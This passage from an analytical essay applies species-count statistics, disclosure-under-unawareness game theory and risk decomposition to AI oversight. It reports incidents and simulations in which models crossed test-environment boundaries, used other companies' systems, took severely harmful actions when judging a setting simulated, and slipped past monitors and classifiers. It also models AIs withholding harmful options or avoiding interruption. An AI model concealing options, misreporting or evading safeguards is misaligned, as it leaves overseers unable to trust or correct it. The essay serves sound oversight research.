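The four runs in the largest incident also weren't independent, and only runs with an open connection could have produced an incident. If there were 600 such runs (one of the invented figures used earlier), the estimate for each would be 2 / 600, or 0.3 per cent, which is more than 200 times higher. The right unit for an overseer to sample may be the test environment, since a misconfiguration affects every run in it. Counting the environments with a fault that no other environment shared would then be more informative than counting runs.

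The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, doesn't settle how good the July estimate was, because it came from outside the 141,006 runs.

### An urn with a black ball

The Good–Turing estimate is zero whenever no kind has appeared exactly once, and it is undefined before the first case. To predict whether the next animal they catch will belong to a new species, biologists and statisticians have developed models that avoid both problems.

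Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, explains the models with a mental urn. At first it holds only a black ball of weight θ, which stands for novelty. The chance of drawing a ball is proportional to its weight. After drawing a coloured ball, you put it back with another of the same colour. After drawing the black ball, you put it back with a ball of a new colour, which has weight 1 − α, and a further black ball of weight α. After n draws that have produced k colours, with colour j drawn n_j times:

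P(new colour) = (αk + θ) / (n + θ)

P(colour j) = (n_j − α) / (n + θ)

Here α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell developed this version in the 1990s. If α is 0, the chance of a new colour is θ / (θ + n), a rule that Warren Ewens introduced in population genetics in 1972. If α is 0 and θ is 1, the chance is 1 / (n + 1), which goes back to Augustus De Morgan in 1838 and is probably the oldest rule of its kind.

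Suppose the first three draws produce red, red and blue, and θ is 1.

| | New colour next, if α = 0 | New colour next, if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any draw | 1 | 1 |
| After red | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| After red, red | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| After red, red, blue | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| After red, red, red instead | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With α at 0, the chance of further novelty falls to 0.25 whether the third ball is blue or red. With α at 0.5, discovering blue keeps the chance at 0.50, while another red ball would have lowered it to 0.375. In general, a discovery raises the chance of another exactly when the chance before the draw was below α. The urn can therefore reproduce all three of Karni and Vierø's reactions, and it adds a reason for them. Someone who thought new kinds were rare should raise their estimate of the chance of finding another when one appears, provided they believe that discoveries tend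 to lead to more discoveries.

Karni and Vierø had contrasted their approach with this tradition, in which probabilities come from the symmetry of the sampling and the person's own beliefs play no part. Schipper combines the two approaches by deriving the urn rules from preferences among bets. Before sampling starts, people can't bet on red or blue because they have never heard of either. But they can bet that the third object will be the same as the first, or that the second will be new, since these bets identify objects only by when they first appear.

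Schipper's central condition, partition exchangeability, is that people judge two patterns equally likely if they contain the same number of kinds seen once, the same number seen twice, and so on. For example, "the first two objects match and the third is new" should be as good a bet as "the first is never repeated and the last two match". Schipper also assumes that no pattern has probability zero, that the chance of seeing a known kind again depends only on its count and on n, and that the chance of a new kind depends only on k and n. People who satisfy all these conditions must follow the two formulas for some α and θ. They also keep the odds between known kinds the same when a new one appears, which partition exchangeability alone doesn't require.

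The derivation also shows how to find the two parameters. If an overseer cares only about average winnings, has an α of 0, and would pay 0.20 for a ticket that pays 1 when the second incident differs in kind from the first, then θ / (θ + 1) = 0.20, so θ is 0.25. When α isn't 0, two bets placed after the third incident determine both parameters.

Another way to choose θ is to find the value at which the expected number of kinds equals the number seen in the record. Under Ewens's rule, the expected number after n draws is the sum of θ / (θ + i − 1) for i from 1 to n. The table applies several rules to the July counts, including a 1973 rule by Theo Kuipers that is not partition exchangeable. Under Kuipers's rule, the chance of novelty is (k + δ/2) / (n + δ) for some positive δ.

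| Rule | Chance that the next run brings a new kind, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Kuipers, with δ = 2 | 3.5 |
| Good–Turing | 1.4 |
| Ewens, fitted to the six incident runs (θ ≈ 1.7) | 0.9 |
| De Morgan | 0.7 |
| Ewens, fitted to all 141,006 runs (θ ≈ 0.25) | 0.2 |

All five estimates use the same counts, yet the highest is about twenty times the lowest. The two Ewens estimates differ by a factor of five only because one counts the ordinary runs as a kind and the other doesn't, which seems like a minor decision. With so few incidents, the choice of rule affects the estimate much as a prior normally would, so an overseer should report the range and say which rule they prefer and why.

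### Unseen bugs and unseen behaviour

Software testers had to estimate how much was still undiscovered before AI overseers did. Fuzzing tools run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. If a week of fuzzing finds no errors, engineers still need to know the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input would have exposed one. In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed treating this as a species problem, in which each input is a draw and the parts of the program it exercises are the species. If errors also count as species, any input that exposes a new error also discovers a new species, so the chance of discovering a new species is an upper limit on the residual risk. For example, if 30 parts of the program have each been reached by exactly one of 10 million inputs, the estimated limit is 30 in 10 million, or 3 in a million.

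Many fuzzers, however, keep the inputs that reached new parts of the program and vary them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the ordinary estimators then substantially understate the risk, and that an engineer who relies on them may stop far too early. They developed estimators that account for this adaptation. People who attack an AI system to find its weaknesses also build on what worked before, and the system itself may do the same when it looks for a way through a test. Applying f₁ / n to either record would probably give too low an estimate for the same reason.

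*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) forecasts behaviour that is too rare to show up in a small test but may appear once a model handles far more requests. For each test request, the researchers estimate the probability that the model responds with some undesirable behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests, so they can extrapolate it. Suppose the largest probability is 1 in a million among 100 requests, 1 in 100,000 among 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 among 10,000. Extrapolating gives 1 in 10 among 10 million. In practice, the researchers could predict behaviour at up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

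This helps an overseer estimate how often the known shortcut will appear after release. It can't estimate the probability of "something else", because the researchers have to name a behaviour before they can measure how likely it is.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li et al., 2025) presents KnowSum, a method for estimating how much a model knows beyond what it has shown, for example how many mathematical theorems it could name. KnowSum counts how often each item appears in the model's answers and uses those frequencies to estimate how many more the model knows. Li and colleagues found that evaluations which count only observed answers miss a substantial amount of knowledge, and that including the unseen knowledge changes how some models rank.

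This kind of estimate is much better suited to theorems than to misconduct. Researchers can ask the same model the same question as often as they like, and they can usually tell whether two answers name the same theorem. An overseer looking for misconduct has runs of different tests on different models, and has to decide after the fact whether two strange events were of the same kind.

### When the next model can do new things

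All the urn rules except Kuipers's assume exchangeability, which in practice means that whatever produces the cases stays the same from one draw to the next. A known kind followed by a new one must be as likely as the reverse. Good–Turing relies on a similar assumption, because it treats a randomly chosen past case as representative of the next one. A more capable AI model can break this assumption by doing things that earlier models couldn't.

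Suppose an old model's 100,000 runs produced two kinds of incident that were seen once each. The estimated chance that the next run produces an unseen kind is then 2 in 100,000. The model's successor uses a new kind of route in one run out of 1,000, so the old estimate is at least 50 times too low for it. After 1,000 runs of the new model, there is a 63 per cent chance that the overseer has seen the new behaviour. If they have seen it once, pooling the old and new runs gives 3 / 101,000, or about 3 in 100,000, while the new runs alone give 1 / 1,000. Pooling makes the estimate look better supported but hides the most important change.

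The order of discoveries partly tests whether the runs are exchangeable. If they are, kinds seen only once should be spread evenly through the record. Suppose four such kinds all appeared in the most recent fifth of the runs. Under exchangeability, the probability of that is about 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, so the overseer should stop treating the old and new runs as exchangeable. The check works only after the new behaviour has started to appear, so a clean result when a new model is released gives no information about what that model will do.

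It may be better to treat each model as a single draw. If three of the last five models did something that none of their predecessors had done, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives a chance of (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 0.57, that the sixth will also do something new. Five models are a tiny sample, and developers may change their training methods before the sixth. But the overseer at least gets an estimate of whether the next model will do something new, and a 0.57 chance of that is compatible with a very small chance in any particular run.

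Schipper also points out that discoveries in the urn models never overturn a person's other beliefs, because the models cover only whether something new turns up, not what it is. A harmless new way to fail a test and a way into another company's systems would both count as new colours. An overseer can use the counts to decide how large the reserve should be, but has to judge separately how bad the things it covers might be.

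## What the way an option came to light reveals

The Good–Turing estimate and the urn models treat every discovery as one more draw. But an overseer may learn of an option by searching for it, by running into it while doing something else, by hearing about it from another organisation, or because the AI system shows it to them. These routes differ in what determines whether an option gets noticed and in what probably remains hidden.

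### Searches, accidents, news and reports

An overseer who searches knows where they looked and for how long, so they can estimate what they missed. One way is to compare two separate searches, as ecologists do to count animals. Suppose two teams look separately for ways to cheat on a test. The first finds six, the second finds five, and three are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's six, which suggests that it finds about half of all the ways to cheat. Its five would then be about half the total, so there are about ten. The teams have found eight between them, which leaves about two. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, as people with similar training often do.

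Options discovered by accident are mostly conspicuous ones. Suppose a system has ten ways to cheat that leave an obvious trace and ten that leave almost none. If staff who aren't looking notice half of the first group and a twentieth of the second, they will find about five of the obvious ways and probably no more than one of the others. Most of the ways they haven't found will therefore leave almost no trace. An accidental discovery after a thorough search also shows that the search had a gap. Anthropic's staff came across the January incident in this way.

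News from another organisation is only indirect evidence about the overseer's own system, and incidents that outsiders noticed are more likely to become public. But the news also lets the overseer check their earlier searches. If the same option was available on their own machines, those searches missed it. The three incidents that Anthropic found after OpenAI's disclosure were therefore evidence about Anthropic's earlier reviews as well as its models.

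An AI system can reveal an option by taking it or by reporting it. If the system takes the option, the overseer learns something about its propensity to act that way. If the system only reports the option, the overseer learns less about that propensity and has to ask which other options the system found but didn't report.

### Correcting for what gets reported

Suppose an AI reports 90 per cent of the harmless options it finds and 10 per cent of the harmful ones. The overseer receives reports of nine harmless options and one harmful one. Dividing each count by its reporting rate gives an estimate of 10 harmless options (9 / 0.9) and 10 harmful ones (1 / 0.1). The AI therefore found about equal numbers of each, even though most of the options it reported are harmless. About nine of the ten it left out are harmful.

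The estimate for harmful options is very rough because it depends on a single report. At a reporting rate of 10 per cent, a 95 per cent interval for the number found runs from 1 to about 50. An overseer who receives no reports of harmful options can't assume the AI found none, since an AI that had found ten would report none of them 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Usually the overseer doesn't know the reporting rates. One harmful report is then compatible with very different totals.

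| Share of harmful options the AI reports | Harmful options it has probably found | Of these, unreported |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 |

An overseer can't tell which row is right by collecting more reports of the same kind, because the expected number of reports depends only on the number of harmful options the AI has found multiplied by the fraction it reports. Likewise, if reports of harmful options rise from one to five, the AI may have found more of them, or a change in training may have made it report half of them instead of a tenth.

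The overseer can estimate the AI's reporting rate by planting harmful options in a test and checking the logs to see which ones the AI found. If it found ten and reported two, the rate is about 20 per cent, so a single report from ordinary use suggests that the AI found about five harmful options. But with only ten cases, the rate could be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent, which puts the total between 2 and 40. The AI might also report more when it suspects a test. This calculation covers only options the AI has found, so the overseer still needs a discovery rate to estimate how many neither of them has found.

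### Why silence usually gives the game away

Economists have an argument that would make these corrections unnecessary. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a good and can prove it but can't lie about it. The quality is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the buyer orders a number of units equal to the quality she expects. If the seller says nothing, she expects 2, so a seller with quality 3 gains by proving it. The buyer then knows that a silent seller has quality 1 or 2 and expects 1.5, so a seller with quality 2 gains by proving it too. Only a seller with the worst quality has nothing to gain, so the buyer can conclude that a silent seller has quality 1.

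Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved a general version in 1986. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, derive the same result from cautious reasoning, in which each player treats as possible every strategy of the other that earlier steps haven't ruled out. Without this caution, a buyer who sees a certificate for "quality 1 to 3" could assume 3, and the seller would no longer have to reveal anything.

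An overseer could use the argument if an AI system could easily prove where each answer came from. An overseer who already knew about outside systems could then treat a missing proof as a sign that the AI had used one of those systems.

### Why the argument fails when the buyer is unaware

Heifetz and colleagues then give the good a feature that the buyer has never thought of. The feature makes a high-quality good better and a low-quality good worse. The quantities below are invented, but their order follows the example.

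| The good | Units sold if the buyer knows about the feature | Units sold if she has never thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, with the feature | 1 | 2 |
| Low quality, without it | 2 | 2 |
| High quality, without it | 3 | 3 |
| High quality, with it | 4 | 3 |

A seller whose good is in the bottom row tells the buyer about the feature and sells four units instead of three. A seller whose good is in the top row doesn't mention it and sells two instead of one. The buyer still learns whether the quality is high or low, because she knows to ask about that. But she can't hold the seller's silence about the feature against him. The model represents awareness with ordered state spaces, and in hers nobody could have mentioned the feature. She gives it no probability, so his silence can't make her more suspicious.

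In this example, buyers hear about the feature only when it is good news. But a buyer who has heard of it can infer that earlier sellers who didn't mention it probably weren't selling high-quality goods with the feature, since they would have said so. Similarly, an overseer who has learned about outside systems can reread the AI's earlier accounts of its work and look for what they left out.

Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested the theoretical prediction that information is fully revealed only to buyers who know it has two dimensions. In their experiment, some buyers knew this and others were unaware of the second dimension. According to Heifetz and colleagues, the results gave the prediction some support.

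Mentioning a possibility can also reveal something about the person who mentions it. *Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (Ozbay, 2007) studies how a decision maker forms beliefs about contingencies that a better-informed announcer brings up. In a variant that Heifetz and colleagues analyse, the announcer knows whether one of three states is certain or all three are equally likely. The decision maker has thought only of state 1. Both players receive the amount shown.

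| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| State 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the announcer says nothing, the decision maker chooses left. If he mentions only state 2, she can infer that he did not know state 1 was certain. If he had known it was, he would have kept quiet and received 3, because mentioning state 2 might have led her to choose middle, which yields nothing in state 1. She therefore chooses middle. If he mentions both new states, she infers that all three states are equally likely and chooses right, which always yields 2.

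If a colleague who wants the test to go well brings up outside systems without being asked, they probably have some reason to think outside systems matter here. The overseer has then gained evidence as well as awareness of a new option, and may have grounds to change the odds they assigned before.

### Choosing which options to show

The person who knows the options often wants something different from the person who approves them. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) models a principal who lets an agent choose from a list of permitted actions. The agent will learn which action suits the circumstances, but always prefers a higher one than the principal does. For example, a procurement manager may prefer more expensive products than the company needs. Before the principal writes the list, the agent can tell her about actions she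 doesn't know.

A fully aware principal typically permits every action up to a cap. If she doesn't know the action at the cap, the agent does best by hiding the actions near it and revealing those farther from it in both directions. She must then choose between a limit that is too low and one that is too high, and the agent can choose which actions to hide so that she accepts the high one.

For example, suppose the agent's ideal action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the principal's ideal is always 0.2 lower, and each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and their ideal. Solving the model with these values gives the following results.

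| | Principal knows every action | Agent hides the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the principal permits | 0 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.43, and 0.77 |
| Principal's average loss | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| Agent's average loss | 0.021 | 0.007 |

The agent loses some flexibility between 0.43 and 0.60, but that loss is small compared with his gain from being able to choose 0.77. If the principal had known about 0.60 from the start, the agent would have gained nothing by hiding anything. The more the two disagree, the wider the gap the agent would like to create.

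An AI asking for access to a computer might propose either reading one folder, which is too little for the job, or controlling the whole machine, and leave out an intermediate permission that the overseer has never heard of. An overseer who sees only a mild option and a drastic one has good reason to look for something in between before approving either.

Auster and Pavoni contrast this principal with one who can describe every action but doesn't know which are available. The second principal would permit the whole range, including the middle, and the agent couldn't create a gap in it. They found evidence for the model in a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Investors who knew less about finance were offered fewer products and saw those products as more extreme.

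Whether the principal lists what she forbids or what she permits also affects what the agent reveals. If she lists only what she forbids, he may do anything she hasn't thought of, so he has no reason to tell her about it. If she lists what she permits, he has to reveal a new action before he can use it. She can also let him propose new actions once he knows the circumstances. Under some conditions this benefits both of them, but it gives him a reason to hold options back at first and reveal them when they are most persuasive. She can't compare his proposal with others he might have made, so she learns less from it than a fully aware principal would.

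*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who doesn't know a supplier's costs and is unaware of some of the possible ones. Before she offers a menu of contracts, the supplier can tell her that other costs are possible, without saying that they are his. In the main example, the cost per unit is just under 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer has never thought of 3.

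A supplier with the highest cost speaks up because no contract on the original menu would cover his costs. Less obviously, suppliers with lower costs speak up too. The table shows the calculation for a buyer who considers all the costs she knows of equally likely, using an invented value for the goods.

| Supplier's cost per unit | Contract before the buyer knows of cost 3 | Contract afterwards |
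|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 10 units for 16 | 10 units for 18 |
| About 2 | 6 units for 12 | 6 units for 14 |
| About 3 | none he would accept | 2 units for 6 |

A supplier with a cost of about 2 could now take the contract for 2 units at a price of 6 and make a profit of about 2. To get him to deliver 6 units, the buyer has to pay him 2 more than before, and she has to pay the cheapest supplier more for the same reason. The quantities for the old costs don't change because the buyer keeps the old odds between them, as reverse Bayesianism requires. Since every supplier gains by speaking up, she can't infer a supplier's cost from the disclosure. But with more than three possible costs, some of the cheaper suppliers may prefer to keep quiet, because the buyer might concentrate on expensive suppliers and no longer write a contract that suits the cheaper ones.

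If the buyer is instead unaware only of lower costs, no supplier mentions them, because doing so would make that supplier look expensive. A buyer who relies on suppliers for information will therefore hear about complications but not savings. An overseer who asks an AI how long a task should take could get a similarly one-sided answer if the AI benefits from having more time.

Better incentives can sometimes solve the problem. Pram and Schipper show in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) that a planner can get participants to share what they are aware of without being fully aware herself. Participants report what they know, a mediator tells everyone about the possibilities reported, and participants revise their reports until nobody has anything to add. The method relies on payments that participants value in a known way, but an overseer can't assume that an AI values any payment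 that way.

### When the AI sees the danger and the supervisor cannot

An AI and its supervisor may want the same thing and still fail to prevent a harm that the AI foresees. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether a shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see, but the robot doesn't know how much the operator minds accidents. It can go ahead or ask, and the operator can stop it only if it asks.

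For an operator who cares about accidents, the action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the probability that the shelf is faulty at 0.30. The action's expected value is then 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot proceed. She would stop it only if that probability were above 430 / 1,270, or about 0.34.

Now suppose the shelf is faulty and the robot knows it. If the operator treats a request for attention as routine, her estimate stays at 0.30 and she approves the action. The robot can predict this and would lose 100 by asking, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is faulty, she stops it at once when it asks. The robot thinks there is only an even chance that she minds accidents, but asking is still worthwhile because it saves 0.5 × 840 = 420 on average and loses 100. This holds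 however rare faulty shelves are, as long as the robot's probability that she minds is above about 0.12.

Even a weak signal can be enough. In this example, the operator should stop the robot if it is just 1.2 times as likely to ask when the shelf is faulty as when it is sound, since that raises her probability of a fault from 0.30 to 0.34. This is enough only because she was already close to the threshold. If she had started at 0.05, the robot would have to be almost ten times as likely to ask when the shelf was faulty.

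Without a credible signal, the operator can still learn from accidents. Retrievals from a faulty shelf topple a stack or drop an item nine times in ten, and retrievals from a sound shelf never do, so a single accident proves that the shelf is faulty. When outcomes are less conclusive, Tong shows that the expected number of runs she needs is roughly the required change in her belief, measured in log-odds, divided by the average information per run. The robot can reduce that number by asking every time, even if she takes its warnings into account only from the next run on.

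The operator is uncertain about the shelf but aware of the danger. She assigns a probability of 0.30 to the shelf being faulty and knows what a request for her attention would mean. If she had never thought of the shelf failing, the request alone might not tell her what to look for. The robot would have to name the bracket, much as Ozbay's announcer names a new state.

### When the AI's aims are uncertain

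All these models assume that the informed party's payoff is known. The seller wants to sell more, the agent wants higher actions, the supplier wants profit, and the robot wants whatever the operator wants. An overseer seldom knows an AI system's aims this well, or whether the system has stable aims that govern what it reports.

Some of the results don't depend on the AI's aims. An overseer can't draw conclusions from silence about something they have never conceived of. The correction for reporting rates applies whether an AI leaves out harmful options to conceal them or because its training favoured short summaries. A list of permitted actions guards against unknown options better than a list of forbidden ones, provided that something enforces it.

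Predictions about which options are missing depend on the agent's aims. Auster and Pavoni can say where the gap will be because they know that the agent prefers higher actions. If the agent preferred lower ones, the principal would need a minimum instead of a cap, and the gap would be around that minimum. The argument that silence means bad news also depends on the seller caring what the buyer concludes. An AI that doesn't care what its overseer concludes might leave out both good and bad news.

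The warehouse result is the most fragile of these because it depends on the robot and the operator sharing a goal. A robot whose goal was to finish the job regardless of the damage would have no reason to ask, and the operator couldn't stop it. If an overseer sees few requests, the system may therefore be safe, or it may be avoiding interruption.

Options that the overseer finds independently can help it tell these apart. Suppose the overseer assigns a probability of 0.8 that an AI is forthcoming and reports 90 per cent of the harmful options it finds, and 0.2 that it is reticent and reports 10 per cent. The overseer then finds a harmful option, and the logs show that the AI had already found it but not reported it. The probability that the AI is reticent rises from 0.2 to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.69. The share of harmful options that the overseer expects the AI to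 report falls from 0.74 to 0.35, so the overseer should now infer more unreported harmful options from each one the AI has reported. If the AI had reported the option itself, the probability that it is reticent would have fallen to about 0.03. If the logs show that the AI never found the option, its silence is no evidence either way.

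## Turning a surprise into a new risk estimate

Once an overseer has added the outside system to the list and reserved some probability for what is still missing, they can say how likely the AI system is to do various things. To estimate the risk, they also need to know how much harm would follow. For one harmful option, the expected harm in a run is a product of four factors:

risk = P(the option is open) × P(the system takes it, if it is open) × P(the safeguards fail, if the system takes it) × size of the harm, if they fail

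The risk from each option is the product of three factors. The first is the chance that the option is open, meaning that the route exists and the system is able to use it. The second is the system's propensity to use it. The third is the chance that safeguards fail, where safeguards are the monitors, automatic blocks and people that could still stop the action or limit its effects. The total risk is the sum of these products over every option on the list, plus an allowance for options nobody has found.

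Suppose a colleague asks an overseer about outside systems before anything has happened, and the overseer makes the estimates in the first column below. Then, during a run, the AI takes its answer from another company's system, and no safeguard stops it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route is open | 0.01 | 0.05 | × 5 |
| The system takes it | 0.05 | 0.2 | × 4 |
| The safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.3 | × 3 |
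| Probability of a harmful incident in one run | 0.00005 | 0.003 | × 60 |
| Expected harm in one run, at $10 million per incident | $500 | $30,000 | × 60 |

Each of the three changes is moderate, but together they raise the risk per run sixty-fold. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one harmful incident rises from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent.

A single incident can justify all three changes. Suppose the overseer reached the 0.05 for propensity by giving a 3/4 chance that the system never takes such a route and a 1/4 chance that it takes it one time in five. Seeing it happen once rules out the first hypothesis and raises the estimate to 0.2. The 0.01 could similarly reflect a 1/5 chance that the route is open in 5 per cent of runs, and the 0.1 a 1/3 chance that the safeguards miss 30 per cent of attempts, with the rate otherwise zero in both cases. The incident shows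 that the worse hypothesis is true in all three cases. The overseer had given that combination a probability of 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/60, so the risk rises sixty-fold. If the 0.05 had instead come from hundreds of runs with the route open, one more case would hardly change it.

Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the three new estimates is twice the correct value, their product is eight times too high. The correct figure would then be about 0.0004, still 7.5 times the old one. The overseer can therefore be more confident that the risk has risen than about how much.

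### When the factors depend on each other

The formula is exact only if each factor is conditional on the ones before it. But an overseer may take the safeguards' failure rate from a test on a broad mix of attempts, when the relevant rate is the one for attempts this system would make. In the invented example below, the system is convinced in one run out of five that nothing around it is real.

| With the route open | Share of runs | System takes it | Monitor would miss it | Both |
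|---|---|---|---|---|
| System convinced that nothing is real | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Other runs | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.06, but the correct figure is 0.15, so the probability of a harmful incident in a run is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, not 0.003. Anthropic found a link of this kind in the Mythos 5 incident, where the reasoning that led the model to continue also led a monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong.

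The first two factors can also depend on each other, since a badly built test is more likely to have both an open route and a task with no honest solution. In the January incident, the model accidentally made its own task unsolvable and tried to give up, but a second fault in the test prevented it from stopping, and it then looked elsewhere for a way to finish. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise is solvable in principle, because AI agents often look for other ways to finish an exercise that isn't.

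An overseer who trusts the first two factors but knows only the safeguards' average failure rate can narrow the risk to somewhere between 0 and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, because the safeguards might fail in none of the runs where the system takes the route, or in all of them.

The overseer's doubts about the factors may also have a common source. In the sixty-fold revision, the overseer treated the three worse hypotheses as independent, but one careless contractor could leave routes open, set unsolvable tasks and install weak monitors. Suppose that if the route is open in 5 per cent of runs, the other two worse hypotheses are certain to be true. Before the incident, the probability that all three were true was then 1/5, not 1/60, and the risk was 0.0006, twelve times the overseer's estimate. The incident still raises the risk to 0.003, but that is only a fivefold rise. The remaining factor of twelve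 corrects a mistake in the first estimate.

### What a test can say about each factor

Completing a task in a test shows the overseer that a system has the ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set a lower bound on a system's abilities but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything the system can do. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a certain type of software flaw in a benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts.

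Barnett and Thiergart think this matters less when people misuse AI, because testers only need to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. But a system acting on its own might use abilities that no person has found a way to draw out.

Later work supports this argument. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, letting them process ten to a thousand times as much text as usual and submit repeated answers. Larger budgets substantially improved scores in cybersecurity, mathematics and several other areas, though some benchmarks gained much less. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget may understate ability more with each generation. A model may fail simply because its budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues recommend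 reporting ability as a curve against budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the overseer has measured only part of what the system can do.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a published claim about a model's abilities is only about the configuration tested unless it explains how the testers drew those abilities out. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), testers generally can't yet show that a system lacks a particular dangerous ability or tendency.

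A failed test is some evidence that the system lacks the ability being tested. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the system can use a certain route. If a short test would reveal the ability 30 per cent of the time when it exists, a failure lowers the probability to 0.41. If a thorough test would reveal it 90 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 0.09. An overseer who reports a failed test should therefore also estimate how often the test would reveal the ability if it existed.

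A perfect test score gives only a lower bound on an AI's ability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

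The other factors have a similar asymmetry.

| Factor | What a bad result shows | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The option is open | The route exists and the system can use it | Other routes, or the same one with more time or better tools |
| The system takes it | It does so under at least some conditions | Rare conditions, or different behaviour outside tests |
| The safeguards fail | They miss at least this kind of attempt | Kinds of attempt that nobody has tried |
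| Size of the harm | Harm can be at least this large | Worse harm from the same action elsewhere |

An overseer can do better on the first factor than the table suggests. Cutting a connection is much stronger evidence that a route is closed than searching for a route and not finding one.

A model's propensity to misbehave is harder to estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some requests, harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a test of 100 tries will find no harmful answers 99 per cent of the time. The paper offers a method that needs only 5 per cent as many samples as ordinary sampling, but the overseer still has to choose which requests to test. Barnett and Thiergart write that giving a system an apparent chance to misbehave unseen can prove it is misaligned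 but can't prove it is aligned, because it may recognise the test.

Tests of safeguards can also give very different results for different incidents. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in one of its coding products. The classifier would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. The average, about 43 per cent, describes none of the three well. The share of blocked actions also isn't the chance of stopping an attack, which depends partly on how the model responds to a block. In limited experiments, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar again.

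### Propensity in a simulated replication

Seven real runs are too few to estimate a propensity, so Anthropic's simulations are a better source. The first column below shows the rate of severely harmful actions for all eight models Anthropic tested on the security exercise with no solution within its scope. The second column shows how often the models tried to cross the boundary of their test environment in other kinds of work, on tasks they couldn't finish without probing or breaking that boundary.

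| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to cross the boundary in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in the security exercise, but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. The second column shows a clearer improvement. Mythos 5.1 scored 33 per cent in one simulation and zero in the other, so an overseer can't use a single number for its propensity. In a third simulation, modelled on the OpenAI incident, none of these eight models carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating carried it out in 38 per cent of runs.

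Anthropic is cautious about how far these results generalise. The auditor's provocation probably inflated the rates, and Anthropic has reservations even about how precisely the tests rank its models. The most serious problem is that the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

To forecast behaviour in the real world, an overseer would need to know how often a model mistakes reality for a simulation. Suppose a model concludes that it is in a simulation in 60 per cent of simulated runs and acts harmfully in about half of those, or about 30 per cent of all simulated runs. If it reached the same conclusion in only 10 per cent of real runs, it would act harmfully in about 5 per cent of them.

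This correction assumes that the stated belief drives the behaviour, which may not be true of every model. When Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

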